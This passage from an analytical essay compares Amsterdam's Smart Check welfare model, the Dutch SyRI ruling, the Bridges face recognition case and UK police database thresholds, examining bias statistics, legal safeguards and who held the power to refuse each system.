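This correction also substantially widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. When groups differ in how often they need investigating, an imperfect model can't equalise every measure of fairness at once. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, had warned that correcting for migration background could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, worse off. The city's bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

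### How the model passed its assessment and failed its pilot

According to the city, the pilot ran from April to August 2023 and covered 1,582 applications. Smart Check flagged 408 of them, or 26%. The bias had reversed, and women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Dutch applicants were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

The city's evaluation found that the model selected cases more effectively than caseworkers and produced fewer false positives, but Lighthouse Reports found that it mainly increased the number of investigations and was barely better at finding cases that deserved one. Neither comparison is very strong, because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot and the city had no caseworker results from the same period.

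One likely cause of the extra flags was the threshold. Smart Check flagged anyone with a score above 0.56, but it was trained on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which the city had labelled as justified. Ordinary applicants are much less likely to need investigating. Suppose a model flags 70% of the people who need investigating and 30% of those who don't. If half of all applicants need investigating, 30% of its flags are wrong, but if only 10% do, 79% are wrong. An assessment based on past investigations would therefore underestimate the share of wrong flags.

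The reversed bias is harder to explain, and the difference between men and women could be due to chance. If equal numbers of men and women applied in the pilot and the model wrongly flagged 110 women and 90 men, that would match the reported 22% gap. But the 95% confidence interval would range from women being 6% less likely than men to be wrongly flagged to 59% more likely. The city called its own bias analysis inconclusive.

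In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable. The city had chosen a measure of fairness but apparently no maximum gap. If it had set a limit of 10%, it could have calculated how large the pilot needed to be. With error rates like those in the example, and no true difference between men and women, the city would have needed about 12,000 applications to show that the gap was below 10%. At the pilot's pace that would have taken around three years, whereas the project's manager had wanted another 12 months.

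The city still had good reason to stop. De Zwart had advised it that the model's usefulness did not justify the risk of automating unequal treatment, and the pilot had given it little reason to disagree. The city also knew how badly such a system could go wrong, because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over a childcare benefits scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

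But stopping the model did not remove the risk of discrimination. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, according to the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, described this as "a bit like no decision". A complete assessment would also have rated the caseworkers' screening and listed safeguards for it. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

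### SyRI and the safeguards nobody could check

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a Dutch government system that linked data from different agencies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Its risk model gave points for suspicious combinations of facts, and anyone whose score passed a cut-off became a potential hit. An analysis unit then decided whether to issue a risk report, which marked the person as worth investigating. Civil society groups, a trade union and two writers challenged the law behind SyRI.

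The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) reports that the judges agreed with the government that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the sums involved were large. The government estimated welfare fraud at between half a billion and one billion euros, which the claimants did not dispute. The judges also held that the government did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked.

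The government's main argument was that the law contained enough safeguards. The judges considered these together and found them insufficient.

| Safeguard | Why the court found it insufficient |
|---|---|
| A closed list of permitted data | The list was so broad that it was hard to think of personal data it left out |
| Agencies had to confirm that each project needed the data | Each agency judged only its own data, and no independent body reviewed the whole project beforehand |
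| Analysts checked potential hits for errors | The way they made the final selection was secret |
| The government had validated the risk model | Neither the public nor the court could see the validation |
| People could ask whether they were in the register of risk reports | Nobody told them that a report existed, so they had little reason to ask |

The court concluded that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life, and declared that it had no binding effect. The government did not appeal.

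The judges found a risk that SyRI would discriminate, because the government had used it only in "problem" districts and its model could link suspicion to low income or an immigrant background. They did not find that it had discriminated against anyone. Since they could not see the indicators, they could not tell whether the safeguards had reduced the risk enough. In risk-register terms, the government had claimed a low residual risk without showing its evidence, and the court did not accept the claim.

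Risk profiling in Dutch welfare continued after the judgment. Çapkurt explains that the country's highest social security court allows municipalities to profile applicants under their general power to investigate, provided they can explain why they selected someone. Smart Check was far more open than SyRI, since the city published its inputs and told applicants about it. Çapkurt still considers it unclear whether the people it flagged could find out why.

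### Bridges and the missing checks for bias

In 2017 South Wales Police began using live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and software compares their faces with a watchlist. If there was no match, the system deleted the scan almost immediately. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged the force after its cameras covered places where he was shopping and, later, protesting. The High Court rejected his claim in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds.

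The first was that the legal framework left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The second followed from the first and concerned the force's data protection impact assessment. The assessment discussed privacy but assumed that the scanning did not infringe the right to private life, so it failed to assess the risks properly or include measures against the excessive discretion.

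The third ground concerned equality law, which requires British public authorities to consider how their policies might discriminate. South Wales Police had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer withheld its training data for commercial reasons. The Court of Appeal found this understandable but held that the force still had to meet its own duty. The court also held that having an officer review each match was not enough, since people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

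In the force's figures, 124 of 188 alerts for men were wrong (66%), as were 84 of 102 alerts for women (82%). The higher percentage for women can't establish bias against them without the number of men and women whom the cameras scanned. If the cameras scanned equal numbers, men were more likely to be wrongly flagged. If they scanned three men for every woman, women were about twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. The force could not tell which was closer to the truth because it had deleted the scans that produced no alert. Deleting them protected passers-by, but a separate trial with volunteers would have provided the data needed to test for discrimination without keeping those scans.

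Bridges lost on proportionality. The Court of Appeal considered the effect on him negligible and held that it did not become weightier because the cameras had scanned many other people too. It said the balance was "not a question of simple multiplication". The Court would not treat half a million brief scans as one serious interference, which limits what an authority can prove by counting people. A count of 5,000 wrongful inspections is still useful, because each inspection is a substantial harm.

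Under the judgment, police could still use face recognition if they had better rules. South Wales Police later resumed using it, relying partly on tests by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute. According to ID Tech, the NPL put the chance of a false match at one in 6,000 when the matching threshold was set at 0.6. At that rate, a camera that scanned 60,000 people would wrongly flag about ten.

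The tests also showed how much fairness can depend on the threshold. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reported in 2023 that false positives rose at 0.58 and 0.56, and that Black people were disproportionately affected. At 0.64 and above, there were no false positives. A test with no errors can show that errors are rare, but not that they would fall equally on everyone. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy points out that London's Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.55 in its ten trial deployments between 2016 and 2019, before anyone had done this research.

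Britain still had no dedicated law on police face recognition when the Home Office, the interior ministry, opened a consultation on one in December 2025. Police relied on national police guidance and on their general common-law powers, which are limited by human rights, equality and data protection law. None of these sets a maximum error rate or a minimum threshold. The EU's AI Act bans most real-time face recognition by police, but the ban does not apply to British forces.

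### The threshold for searching the Police National Database

British police also use face recognition after a crime. They compare an image of a suspect, for example from a security camera, with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns possible matches whose similarity scores exceed a threshold, and trained officers review them.

In December 2025 the Home Office published NPL tests of this system. A press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database gives the false positive rates at one of the lower settings. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people who aren't in the database that return a wrong match.

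| Person in the image | False positive rate | Wrong results per 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

The average rate for Black people is 5.5%, but the rate for Black women is about 25 times the rate for Black men. The average therefore depends on the mix of men and women in the test. A figure of 5.5% implies that slightly more than half of the Black subjects were women, whereas most police suspects are men. If 85% of the Black people police searched for were men, the average would fall to about 1.8%, but the rate for Black women would still be 9.9%.

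According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year. They learned from an earlier NPL review in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across the UK, ordered forces to use a higher threshold for matches. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit.

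The forces' concern was serious, because some of the correct matches that a stricter threshold discards could have led police to a violent offender. But the fall they complained about, from 56% to 14% of searches producing possible matches, doesn't show how many correct matches they lost, because those figures include wrong matches. Out of 1,000 searches, 420 would no longer produce a possible match at the higher threshold. If 20% of those 420 had included the right person, police would lose 84 correct leads and avoid 336 searches that pointed only to innocent people. If 80% had, they would lose 336 correct leads and avoid 84 such searches. Both sets of figures are consistent with the fall from 56% to 14%, but the second makes a much stronger case for the lower threshold.

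Choosing between the thresholds meant deciding how many innocent people police may wrongly suspect for each offender they find. No technical test can settle that. Victims of crime and investigators benefit from extra correct matches, while the harm from wrong matches falls on people in the custody database who resemble a suspect, some of whom were never convicted of anything. Because wrong matches tend to look like the person in the image, Black women are likely to bear a disproportionate share of that harm.

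By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned after a wrong match. Even a mistake that doesn't lead to an arrest can be unpleasant. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says that police in London detained him for 30 minutes after live facial recognition cameras wrongly identified him. The Home Office points out that officers check every result, but most participants in the simulated police searches described earlier picked an innocent person.

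The police chiefs could also have kept the higher threshold for most searches and allowed the lower one for the most serious crimes, with a senior officer's approval and a record of what happened to each person the search returned. Separate thresholds for different groups could equalise error rates, but police would then be treating people differently by race and sex, which would need its own legal justification.

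Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reported that the data protection regulator asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity" after the tests became public. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said that police had been using the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". The Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias, which it planned to test early in 2026 and bring into use that year. Meanwhile, the old system stayed in use, and the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose its threshold. The new algorithm will also need a threshold, and a finding of no significant bias at one threshold may not hold at another.

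### Who could say no

| Case | Who could refuse | Evidence available to them | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | An elected alderman, with the city council's agreement | Bias tests, a live pilot and outside objections | Stopped |
| SyRI | A court, once someone sued | The law and the government's description, but not the risk model | Law struck down |
| Bridges | A court, once someone sued | An impact assessment and incomplete alert figures | Use ruled unlawful, later resumed |
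| Police National Database | Police chiefs | Bias tests and the number of searches with possible matches | Lower threshold restored |

The strength of the evidence against each system does not explain these outcomes. Amsterdam stopped a model over a gap of 22% that may have been due to chance. The police chiefs went back to a lower threshold after learning from a review that their system was biased, and later tests found differences of around a hundredfold at some settings. Amsterdam could return to its caseworkers, while the police had no manual alternative because no officer can search 19 million photographs by eye. But the police chiefs could have kept the software and used it at a stricter setting.

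A better explanation is where the burden of proof fell. The Dutch court and the Court of Appeal expected the authority to show that it had dealt with the risk of discrimination, so missing evidence counted against the system. Groot Wassink took the same approach and said it would have been hard to defend a biased algorithm in public. In the police case, it was the safeguard that had to be justified. It lasted a month because forces could immediately see the leads they had lost, while nobody was counting the innocent people it had spared.

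The people exposed to the risk could not refuse it in any of these cases. Amsterdam's Participation Council came closest, but the city could take its advice on age and ignore its advice to stop. The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the client participation system was not working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam (2024). The people in the custody database had no such body, and they could not object to the lower threshold because they did not know about it until journalists obtained the documents.
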